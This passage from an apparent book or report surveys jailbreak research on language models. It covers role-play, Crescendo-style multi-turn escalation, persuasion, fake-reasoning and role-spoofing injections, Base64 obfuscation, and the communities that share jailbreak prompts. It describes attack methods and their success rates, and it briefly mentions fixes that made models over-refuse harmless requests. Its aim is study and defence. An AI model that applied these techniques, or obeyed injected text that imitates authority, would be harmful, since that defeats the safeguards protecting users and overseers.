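Experienced attackers may well dismiss role-play as a beginner's trick that developers dealt with years ago, and they are largely right about the famous characters. As early as April 2023, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every request that Wei and colleagues made through the AIM character. Only one of their role-play prompts got any harmful answers from the model, and it did so for 9% of requests. Sorokoletova and colleagues count impersonation among the common patterns that models now learn to refuse.

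That fix also made Claude v1.3 refuse a harmless request when it came inside one of the role-play prompts, so the model had apparently learned to refuse because of the role-play framing as well as harmful content. Newer repairs can have the same fault. When Chowdhury and colleagues edited the numbers inside their models to undo the effect of a scenario, the models refused harmful requests more often, but Google's Gemma also refused harmless ones more often, by 87 percentage points.

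Blocking role-play also didn't make Claude v1.3 safe, because at least one of the other methods worked on each of the 32 requests. In the 2026 experiments, unfamiliar personas still worked very well on open models released in 2024 and 2025, which people can keep downloading and using whatever their developers do next.

The strongest commercial models of late 2026 are newer than any in these experiments, so their resistance to role-play is harder to judge. The original DAN prompt is unlikely to work on them, but commercial safeguards were still failing this year. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in May, and that its investigators took less than half a day to obtain detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid. That result concerns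 the safeguards as a whole and can't be attributed to role-play.

A safeguard classifier that reads only the output should be less affected by a story, because it doesn't see most of the story and only has to judge the resulting text, not play a part as the model does. If a wizard in a tale recites working instructions for a weapon, the output still contains those instructions, and they have to be clear enough for the attacker to use.

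This protection has limits. An attacker can ask for the answer in a disguised form, and Wei and colleagues warned that a filter less capable than the model it guards may not recognize it. A passage can also look harmless without the question that prompted it, so Anthropic's newer classifiers evaluate the two together. A classifier that detects only content about weapons would let through much of what people wanted from DAN, such as rude jokes and forbidden opinions.

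## Gradual escalation and persuasion

A role-play prompt usually sets up the whole deception in one message. An attacker can also spread it over a conversation, starting with a question that no model would refuse and going a little further with each message. Researchers call this a multi-turn attack, where a turn is one message and its reply.

One person Inie and colleagues interviewed had tried several times to get a model to explain how to turn the world into paper clips, a stock thought experiment about an AI with a badly chosen goal. The interviewee normally began by asking how to get as many paper clips as possible, and the model suggested building a factory and marketing the product. The interviewee then asked what to do if they needed a thousand tons, or a million. The model kept making suggestions, but the interviewee usually had to press it a good deal more before it would suggest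 converting all the matter on Earth. Asking for that at the start would sound deranged, but after a million tons it is only a further increase in quantity.

### Why small steps work

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) named one version of this attack Crescendo. The attacker asks a general question about a subject, then keeps asking about something in the model's latest reply. The attacker's messages can stay innocuous because the model supplies the specifics.

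The three researchers, all at Microsoft, tried ten tasks by hand on five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They succeeded in 49 of the 50 combinations, although in two of those a separate filter reacted to the output. They allowed themselves four attempts per task, but a single attempt could include several refusals, because when a model refused a question they usually edited it and sent it again.

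A safeguard that checks one message at a time is poorly suited to stopping gradual escalation, because each message can look harmless on its own. Safety training can have the same gap. Developers often use short conversations with a single request to train models to refuse, so a model may have had little training in refusing a tenth request after answering nine.

The context window also fills up with the model's cooperative replies. Ruth, the player in the password game, found that a run of refusals made further refusals more likely, and a run of helpful answers should have the opposite effect. By the tenth turn, a rule in the system prompt may be one sentence followed by several pages of cooperation. *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a 2025 overview of red teaming, describes models that keep little or no history as more resistant to Crescendo, which fits this account.

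Russinovich and colleagues thought that models pay particular attention to text they have written themselves, which would make each answer a precedent for the next. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) investigated this by examining the internal workings of a small open model from Meta and a version hardened with "circuit breakers", extra training that disrupts the model's internal calculations when it starts to write something harmful. In earlier tests, unfamiliar single-message attacks had succeeded against the hardened version 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded against it 54.2% of the time.

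The team trained a classifier to recognise harmful answers from the model's internal activations, and it was more than 99% accurate on ordinary single exchanges. They then fed the final, harmful answer from each of five successful attacks back to the model with varying amounts of the preceding conversation. Although the answer's wording stayed the same, the classifier labelled less of it harmful as more of the conversation was included. Adding just one earlier exchange usually made a large difference.

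Next they pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, so no role tags identified the earlier answers as the model's own. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. At least in this model, earlier answers seem to act as precedents because they are in the text, regardless of who wrote them. A real conversation still helps the attacker, who would otherwise have to write those answers.

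### Whether conversations beat single messages

By 2024, several new defences had nearly perfect scores against automated attacks, almost all of which used a single message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red teamers to attack four of these defences through an ordinary chat window. (Li's co-authors included Riley Goodside, one of the practitioners Inie and colleagues had interviewed.) Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had half an hour per request.

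On three of the defences, the red teamers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, they succeeded 70.4% of the time. That defence's developers had reported no successful automated attacks, though in a different set-up. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% of them needed more than one message.

This was strong evidence that the defences were weaker than their scores suggested. It was poor evidence about the effect of conversation itself, because the human attackers were being compared with automated ones. Li and colleagues warned against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. All four defences also protected the same small model, with no safeguard classifiers around it.

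Later work automated both sides. *AutoAdv* (2025) reported success rates of 86% for attacks over five turns and 35% for single messages. Extra attempts alone might explain this gap, since five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵ = 0.88). Real attempts aren't independent, because a request that fails once is more likely to be a hard one, so the conversation may still have contributed something, but the two percentages aren't enough to determine how much. *MT-JailBench* (2026) argues more generally that a method with a higher success rate may have better prompts, better timing in changing direction, or simply more attempts.

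*M2S* (2025) merged multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, which worked more often than the original conversations on many models. But *MultiBreak* (2026) gave each kind of attack one attempt at the same harmful goals and found that conversations of two to six turns exposed more weaknesses than single prompts written by a specialised attack model.

So the gap in success rates persisted in 2026, at least against that kind of single prompt. The two results are easier to reconcile if success depends on the accumulated text, as the experiment with the pasted conversation suggests. *M2S* started from text that a multi-turn attack had already produced. An attacker starting from nothing has to find that text, and a conversation helps because every reply provides material and a hint about what to try next.

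### Testing tactics that work on people

Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request, such as signing a petition for a new playground, become more likely to agree to a larger one, such as giving money for it. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments may be a closer parallel to a long escalation. Participants pressed a series of buttons they believed gave another person electric shocks, each 15 volts stronger than the last. Grzyb and Doliński, in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, call this "multiple foot-in-the-door", but concede that nobody has shown empirically that it explains why participants continued.

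The foot-in-the-door effect is less reliable in people than its fame suggests. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication of Freedman and Fraser's original experiment. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Other studies have found that it works, but usually weakly, and none has matched the size of the original result.

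The effect was much stronger in a language model. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone, and the team ran every prompt 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations in all. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug, according to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*.

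The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), tested three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. This time every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | What the prompt appeals to | Insult, 2025 (control → persuasion) | Regulated substances, 2026 (control → persuasion) |
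|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's standing | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | An earlier, milder request that the model granted | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | Lack of time | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | What others do | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | Family or a shared identity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

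Commitment, the foot-in-the-door technique of making a small request before a larger one, had the largest effect in both experiments. In the first, GPT-4o mini called the user a jerk every time after it had complied with a request for a milder insult.

The newer models resisted better. Some identified the tactic in their written reasoning, and one wrote that "the user is trying to butter me up". But the second experiment also asked for something more serious than an insult, so the drop can't all be due to better models. The substances were ones the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, so the rates are weak evidence about requests that models almost always refuse.

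In the 2026 study, the control for commitment was the question alone, and models complied 47% of the time. That is higher than the rate for the persuasive versions of authority, liking, reciprocity or unity, so an attacker who used one of those four would, on average, have done slightly or much worse than one who simply asked. The prompts for these principles placed the question in a short scene or added other material, which apparently made the models less likely to comply, and the persuasion made up for only part of that drop.

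### Is it really persuasion?

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman", meaning that it resembles human behaviour without requiring human feelings. They don't know the cause, but they have a plausible guess. Models learn from text in which people defer to experts and follow through on what they have started. Developers then train the models on the preferences of human judges, who tend to like polite and cooperative answers. Both stages of training could lead a model to give way to social pressure.

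One can reasonably argue that the word "persuasion" applies literally here. All seven principles raised compliance in all three of the newer models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The prompts added a social cue but gave the models no better reason to help. If persuasion means changing what someone does through such cues, the models were persuaded, whether or not they feel anything.

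However, the same words can have the same effect on people and models for different reasons. People are thought to honour earlier commitments because they want to be, or appear, consistent. If models did something similar, it should matter a great deal whether an earlier answer was their own, but it made almost no difference in the experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues. The earlier request in the commitment test also put a complete answer to a related question into the context window, and a model may simply have continued the pattern.

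GPT-4o mini was also sensitive to wording that had little to do with persuasion. Its compliance with the request for an insult ranged from 2% to 90% across the control prompts. The 90% came when the prompt included the claim that only 8% of other models had complied, which should have discouraged compliance. Perhaps the mention of a study made the insult seem harmless, but that would be an effect of context, not social proof.

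On this evidence, the idea of persuasion describes what attackers do well enough, but it is doubtful that it explains what happens in the model. It still helps attackers decide what to write next, though relying on it too heavily leads to mistakes, such as sending ten messages to build rapport when one message with the relevant facts would have worked as well.

### Judging whole conversations

Each step in an escalation can look harmless, so the natural defense is to judge the conversation as a whole. A person reading the paper-clip conversation would soon see where it was going, and a safeguard classifier might learn to detect this too.

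A filter that reads the whole conversation would need the right training. The classifier that Bullwinkel and colleagues built was almost perfect on single exchanges, but giving the model more of the conversation made it worse at recognising the harmful answer. *M2S* found that specialised guard models also missed attacks merged into one prompt, so access to all the text isn't enough. Realistic training conversations are hard to collect in advance because each question depends on the model's previous reply. Russinovich and colleagues suggest generating them with an automated attacker.

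A developer could also check the final answer with most of the conversation removed, since the same answer looked more harmful that way. This can't be the only check, since reading answers without their questions was the weakness of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Limiting how much of the conversation the model can see would be a cruder solution, and would make it harder to edit long documents with a chatbot.

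The harder problem is that innocent conversations also escalate. A student may start by asking about the causes of a war and end by asking how its weapons worked. A novelist may ask for a fight scene and then ask three times for it to be nastier. Even trying again after a refusal is a poor sign of malice, since most of the users in Grosse and Ebert's survey who had been refused had tried again.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate monitor would mostly flag people like these. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is a serious attack, and that a monitor catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of other conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 attacks and flag about 10,000 innocent users. If a flag ends the conversation, it will annoy many legitimate users, such as novelists. If it only triggers a check by a second classifier, most of them need never know,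 but that classifier has to distinguish students from attackers who may have asked the same questions up to that point.

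## Formats, encodings and the model's confusion about who is speaking

People use flattery and gradual escalation on one another as well as on models, but other attacks depend on the form of the text. Practitioners often describe these as failures of parsing, the step in which a program works out the structure of its input. For example, a model may mistake a stranger's text for its user's, or a filter may miss a request that the model can read.

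### One stream of text

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which can include web pages it has fetched, and only role tags divide that sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these tags to a workaround. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 might respond to a sum with another sum. Users therefore wrote their questions as a script, with a label for each speaker, so that an answer became the most likely next line. ChatGPT replaced the typed labels with tags that software inserts. Developers later added tags for tool output and for reasoning, the working notes that many newer models write before they answer.

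Anyone can type a label, so developers needed tags that outsiders couldn't fake. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, in which the software marks the start of each message with a special token that nobody can type. If a user or a web page includes the same characters, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens. In principle, even a very small network could therefore always tell who is speaking by finding the most recent special token and reading the role that follows it.

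But models learn from examples, and ordinary conversations don't force them to learn that rule. Users' messages usually sound like requests and tool output usually looks like data, so a model that guesses the speaker from the content will be right about almost every conversation in its training data.

### Imitating official text

Attackers found this weakness by trial and error. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues got past a content filter by typing what looked like an administrator's command in capitals. Another used markers to make it look as if the user's text had ended, so that the model would treat whatever came next as a new instruction. A third pointed out that developers had no way to tell a model which part of its input not to trust, and called the resulting security hole "currently unfixable".

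Ye and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They wanted to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, regardless of its tag. They took neutral passages from the web and put identical copies inside the tags for the system prompt, the user, the model's reasoning, its answer and a tool's output. They then trained a linear probe to predict, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded each token. Because the copies differed only in their tags, the probe could learn only how the tags affected those activations. In real conversations, tag and style nearly always match, so a probe could have learned to recognize style instead.

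They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes. On average, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, while the user's messages and the model's answers scored 5% or less. When the team removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the entire conversation inside user tags, it scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The model apparently had one internal signal for both "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning", and style outweighed the tag when the two conflicted. The same was true of users' messages in 200 other conversations, tested on four open models, where they scored between 76% and 88% as user text even inside the tags for a tool's output.

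The team had already used this weakness to win a red-teaming contest in late 2025. Their attack adds to a harmful request a passage that imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. A model normally acts on its reasoning without checking it again, so it should also act on a passage that it mistakes for its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested the attack on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Without the fake reasoning, the models answered at most 4% of the requests. With it, the success rate averaged about 60%, ranging from 17% for one GPT-5 model to more than 80% for three others. The quality of the argument made little difference, since silly arguments, such as that the request was allowed because the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for more plausible ones.

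To test whether style was responsible, the team had another model rewrite each fake passage in more normal language, keeping the argument but removing the words and sentence structures typical of the target model's reasoning. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, and the passages' average score as reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, lower than the original fakes, probably because the fakes exaggerated its style.

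A closer test on one open model showed how small the cues can be. Rewriting the clipped, note-like sentences as standard prose cut the success rate to 26%, and replacing a single two-word phrase cut it to 42%. A word at the very start of a passage can also be a different token from the same word after a space. For one common word, only the version without the space strongly raised the reasoning score.

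The probe's scores also predicted which attacks would work. Among the 626 attempts with fake reasoning, success rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. Half of these attempts were the rewritten versions, so this partly repeats the earlier result. A second test is stronger evidence because the harmful command never changed. The team hid the command in web pages that an agent (a model that can use tools on its own) had to summarise, and introduced it in 212 different ways, some of which claimed that it came from the user. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text, and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

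This is good evidence that text can gain authority in these models just by sounding as if it comes from someone with authority. The rewriting may have changed more than style, but it probably didn't work by weakening the arguments, since absurd arguments did almost as well as plausible ones. The main limitation is that the team could use its probe only on open models and tried only four, all of moderate size.

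The result may explain why attackers imitate official text. A fake administrator's command only needs to resemble text that carried authority in the model's training, because there is no real check on the sender's identity. However, nobody ran the probe on the models of 2022, and the habit may partly have other causes. One interviewee wrote prompts in the correct, formal style of a professor addressing a student, and suspected this worked because badly written questions on the internet tend to get bad answers.

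Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues mention that Claude sometimes writes something that sounds like a user's command in its own answer, then later treats it as a real instruction. An agent that asks for permission before doing something risky could in effect give itself permission this way.

### How newer models tell speakers apart

The study shows only that the tested models didn't reliably separate privileged text from untrusted text, though the software developer Simon Willison (2026) read it as confirming that models can't. Developers have since trained newer models to do better. Ye and colleagues report that by June 2026 the leading commercial models could mostly resist fake reasoning. But the models seemed to do this by detecting text that didn't sound like their own reasoning, which is still a judgement about style. The team fears that a model trained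 this way will also learn to treat its genuine reasoning as fake. They haven't measured this risk, though it is plausible.

Edelman and colleagues tested several commercial models from 2026 by placing a fake user message in a tool's output, imitating both the wording and the formatting of a real request. In simple office tasks, such as sorting email, every model carried out the fake request more than 95% of the time except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so 72.5% of the time. In a harder test with malicious tasks, Claude Opus 5 refused most requests, but its results were similar whether the request came from the user or the tool's output. It carried out 28.6% of the tasks in the first case and 29.7% in the second. These tests let the attacker insert any characters, whereas some real tools would remove the fake formatting.

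The team then tested wording and formatting separately. To test wording, they put several real messages inside one tool message without marking the boundaries. To test formatting, they filled the messages with random web text and added fake markers. In both tests, they asked the model whether a particular snippet had come from a tool. Wording misled GPT-5.4 more often than fake formatting did, while Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by wording but was misled by formatting. Style therefore explains only part of the confusion, and how much it matters depends on the model.

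Training a model to ignore one cue did little to protect it against the other. Before any extra training, the open model Qwen3.5-27B fell completely for both misleading content and fake formatting. Training it on misleading content protected it well against new examples of that kind, but it still fell for most of the fake formatting. Training it on fake formatting gave it no protection against misleading content. A developer can therefore make progress against known injections and still have a model that fails when an attacker disguises them differently. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a November study of agents that reason before acting, also found that the voice of an injected text could matter more than what it asked for.

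### When abilities spread further than refusals

An attacker can also change the form of a request while keeping its meaning, without trying to confuse the model about who is speaking, as Ruth did with her riddle in the password game. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) call this family of techniques obfuscation. They point out that filters often check only plain English, while models can also read codes, rewordings and other languages.

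A disguised request can also get past the model's own safety training. Wei and colleagues attributed this to mismatched generalisation, which they proposed alongside competing objectives as one of two basic causes of jailbreaks. A model gets its abilities from an enormous and varied collection of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller one, so its abilities extend to kinds of text that its refusals don't cover. For example, a model might refuse to explain lock-picking in English but answer the same question in a code it learned from programming websites. Verse gets past some models, perhaps for a similar reason.

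The researchers' clearest example in 2023 was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of 32 harmful requests and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9% and Claude answered none. The researchers took this as a sign that the opening words of a reply affect whether a model refuses, and that encoding those words weakens the effect.

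GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, answered only 3% of the requests in Base64. Another 91% of its replies were unclear rather than refusals, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 had similar trouble with a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another, and Wei and colleagues predicted that a later model might manage it. Greater capability can therefore create new weaknesses, unless safety training expands to cover the new abilities.

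Combining methods worked even better. The researchers succeeded with up to 94% of the requests on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude when they combined Base64 with other simple methods. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

Rare tokens are an extreme case. A model's vocabulary can include tokens that rarely appeared in its training text, so the model has learned little about how to respond to them. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed experimented with these tokens. One expected attackers to stop using English and write precise instructions that would confuse models in unforeseeable ways.

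Obfuscation doesn't seem to have become the usual approach so far. Damianakis and Psounis collected 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and labelled a selection by method. Among those from standard tests, 252 used obfuscation, and all but four of these also used some other method, while 1,633 combined a manipulated instruction with an imitation of trusted formatting. The datasets contain more English than other languages and reflect what researchers collected, so they may undercount unusual attacks. Obfuscation also has a drawback for the attacker, since Anthropic's tests showed that a model tends to give worse answers when it has to work in code.

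Developers can add known codes and more languages to safety training, or decode messages before a filter reads them. Both measures require developers to know which disguises to expect. Wei and colleagues therefore favoured safeguards about as capable as the model itself, but running a second model of that size on every message would be expensive. The linear probe in Anthropic's newer system may provide some of the same benefit for less money, because it reads the main model's internal numbers, which may reflect whatever that model has decoded.

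### Can instructions be kept apart from data?

NIST's comparison with SQL injection is useful for understanding the attack but misleading about how to prevent it. Suppose someone types a customer's name into a shop's search form, followed by a command to delete every record. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the search command with a blank for the name and sends the typed text separately. Whatever the attacker types, the database treats it only as a name to search for, never as part of the command.

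In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models don't process instructions and data differently, because all they do is predict the next token. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

Special tokens partly answer this argument. They separate messages in a way an attacker can't forge, so the model has the information it needs. But a model has only learned to take some account of that separation, whereas engineers wrote the database software to respect it every time. More training may make a model respect it more often, but nobody can inspect the model and confirm that it always will, as a programmer can with a parameterised query.

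Some researchers are trying to make the separation harder for a model to overlook. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numbers for data, so that the same word has one form in an instruction and another in a document. Edelman and colleagues note that several related designs have made models more resistant to injection, but that their designers didn't test fake special tokens. With any of these designs, the model still has to learn how to use the difference.

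Developers can also catch the confusion as it happens. The software running a model knows the true source of every message, so it can compare that source with the one the model seems to have assigned. Edelman and colleagues built a probe that flags any part of a tool's output that the model is treating as the user's words. In their tests, it separated attacks from normal text almost perfectly, even though they had trained it on conversations made of random tokens. The probe can't detect an injection that works without impersonating anyone.

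Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would do little about encoded jailbreaks. It would stop the model from following orders in a web page, but an encoded jailbreak comes from the user, who is entitled to give instructions. The model would still have to recognise a harmful instruction in an unfamiliar form.

David C recommends assuming that some prompt injection attacks will succeed and limiting the damage they can do. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with fewer privileges can trick it into using its own on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and favours giving a model only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant could not then make payments while reading email from strangers, whatever the emails said. The rule is sound, but it excludes some of the jobs people most want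 an assistant to do, such as reading an invoice and paying it.

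## The communities where attacks are shared

Few attackers work out everything they know on their own. Most of the self-rated experts in Yu and colleagues' experiment adapted jailbreaks that other people had written, tested and posted.

### The Twitter circle of 2022

In the winter of 2022–23, one of the 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed estimated that the whole scene was "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". That was too low, given the number of interviewees and the fact that DAN was already on Reddit, but it may be about right for the number of people whose posts everyone else was reading. The people on Twitter talked in group chats, where one would post something odd and the others would copy, change and repost it. Others swapped prompts on Discord, Slack and even TikTok.

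The interviewee who had performed improvised comedy enjoyed publishing an attack, seeing how people responded and playing along with them. About 100,000 people saw another interviewee's post, in which ChatGPT rewrote the song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*.

The interviewees were careful not to pass off other people's finds as their own, though this would have been easy because nothing in a prompt proves who wrote it. One, who had collected examples in a blog post, made a point of telling the interviewer that most of them were other people's work and that readers could see whose.

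Such collections were useful because hardly anyone kept good records. One interviewee ranked models in a spreadsheet, but others relied on memory and scattered notes, which one called "kind of a jumbled mess". Many felt they ought to be more organised. Most of the community's knowledge was in screenshots, which show that an attack worked once but not how often it had failed.

Professionals learned from these posts too. One red team had based its methods on an academic framework for attacking older systems, whose output was a number. When the output became text, the team started over and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing in the last six months". Professional red teamers also had an invitation-only Slack, whose members could work for any company.

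### Jailbreak Chat and its votes

Early in 2023, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, created a website called Jailbreak Chat to bring together prompts he had seen on Reddit and elsewhere, along with his own (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*). Visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's, and vote them up or down based on how well they worked. He also started a newsletter, which he said had several thousand followers by April.

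Unlike most screenshots, votes recorded failures as well as successes, but they were a crude measure. People voted after trying a prompt with their own requests on whichever version of the model was running that day, and the prompt kept its old votes even after an update stopped it from working. Yu and colleagues found that even jailbreaks that forum users hadn't voted down mostly failed.

OpenAI both encouraged and threatened these users. A spokesperson told Metz that the company wanted people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but that it might warn, suspend or ban anyone who persistently broke its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models. A hobbyist could therefore win the president's approval for something that might get another user banned.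 (Some jailbreakers later took jobs at AI companies.)

Burrell, the researcher at Data & Society, saw Albert and others like him as successors to the phone phreaks, who began exploring the telephone network in the 1950s and learned to make free calls by reproducing its control tones.

### Following 1,405 jailbreaks

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest record of this period. The researchers collected prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three websites, and added two public datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by users' labels and found 1,405 among 15,140 prompts. As a check, three people independently classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

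The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared only one. Just 28 accounts refined and shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, joined discussions of strategy, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

At nine jailbreaks each, these 28 accounts shared only about 250, far fewer than the 632 from accounts that posted once. The regulars were probably more important for keeping jailbreaks working than for supplying them. Most people seem to have read jailbreaks without posting any. Reddit's main jailbreak forum had 13,500 members at the time, while the jailbreaks the team extracted from it came from 183 accounts.

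To see how prompts changed as they spread, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, then used a standard algorithm to find 131 groups of prompts with many links among them. They call these groups of similar texts "communities", although the people who wrote them may never have been in contact.

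About nine in ten of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups involved two accounts, reached two sources and lasted 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people pass on the prompts that work, which leads to more variants. This is plausible, but in their tests on GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 largest groups succeeded only slightly more often than a sample from the other groups (69% of the time, compared with 64%). Whether a prompt became famous may have depended as much on appearing early, or on luck, as on how well it worked.

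A drawback of edit distance is that it would put a jailbreak rewritten from scratch in a different group from the original, even if the idea were the same. An idea could therefore outlast all the groups it appeared in.

### How jailbreaks moved between platforms

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and generally reached websites last, an average of 23 days later. The earliest prompt collected from the DAN group was on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants began to reach other forums and Discord about a month later. But Walker had posted DAN in December 2022, so the collected data missed the beginning. Similar gaps elsewhere could make the real delays longer or shorter than measured.

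From September 2023, websites overtook the forums and supplied more than three-quarters of new jailbreaks. Some groups now started on websites. Shen and colleagues noticed people packaging a jailbreak and a model together as a ready-made service, and using the forums more to advertise it. However, one site accounted for 405 of the 509 jailbreaks from websites, so the change may reflect that site's popularity more than jailbreakers' habits in general.

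Some jailbreaks travelled much more slowly. One group of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The researchers found comments in which users explicitly asked one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Secrecy had a practical purpose, since developers can't train a model to refuse a prompt they have never seen. The people in Inie's study, by contrast, shared openly, but they had been chosen for doing so.

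### How well the jailbreaks worked, and for how long

Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 390 questions that OpenAI's policies forbid it to answer. They then took five jailbreak prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and tried each prompt five times on every question. With a jailbreak prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered 69% of the time on average.

That figure overstates what the jailbreaks achieved, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the time without one. OpenAI's policies then restricted political lobbying and financial advice, but the model readily helped with both. Jailbreaks made a much bigger difference to questions about illegal activity, raising GPT-3.5's answer rate from 5% to 52%.

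Five of the prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both models, and the earliest of these stayed online for over 240 days. It may not have worked that whole time, since the main tests used versions of the models from March 2023. The team also tested two later versions of GPT-3.5, and the average success rate was 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. The best jailbreaks therefore seem to have lasted from at least March to June, and until early November at most.

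After the November update, GPT-3.5 wouldn't answer 1 + 1 if the question came with one of the jailbreaks that had stopped working. OpenAI was apparently detecting the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the user asked for. This defence depended on wording, so small random changes to the most effective prompt raised its success rate from 48% to 86%. Three jailbreaks from the smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time without changes. Two of them came from Discord, which fits the idea that secrecy helped, though two prompts aren't much evidence.

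### Why a later study found much lower success rates

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) used software to monitor Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums for jailbreaks and other attacks from January to May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts, 43% from Discord and 31% from Reddit. None came from X, although the practice had developed there when it was still Twitter. The attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time across nine commercial models.

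| | Shen and colleagues | Gasmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When people posted the prompts | December 2022 to December 2023 | January to May 2025 |
| Prompts in the main test | 55, from the 11 largest groups | 198 |
| Models | Six, available in 2023 | Nine, the newest from 2025 |
| Form of the prompts | As posted, with a forbidden question added | 71 rewrites of each |
| Average success rate, by model | 56% to 87% | 0.6% to 4.1% |

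Better models probably explain part of the difference. In 2023, a single update cut the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 67% to 10%, and developers then had more than a year to keep working on the problem.

The rest of the difference comes from what each team counted. The 2.0% is an average over 71 ways of rewriting every prompt, including putting it into code, translating it and making it look like a configuration file. Many of these changes could easily ruin a prompt that worked as posted, and a real attacker needs only one version that works. Gasmi and colleagues also classed 45% of the replies as neutral, meaning partial or ambiguous, and counted none of them as successes. Their test had no equivalent of the easy questions that GPT-3.5 had answered without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks from public forums had almost certainly become less effective by 2025, but these two studies can't show by how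 much.

The later paper also reports success rates of 11% for prompts it scored as low-risk and 17% for those it scored as moderate, without explaining how they fit with the 2.0%. The number of tests behind these higher rates is exactly a ninth of the total. Since there were nine models, the team may have counted an attack as successful if it worked on any of them. If so, an attack with a 2% chance of working on a typical model had about a 14% chance of working on at least one of the nine, which would matter to an attacker who doesn't care which model answers.

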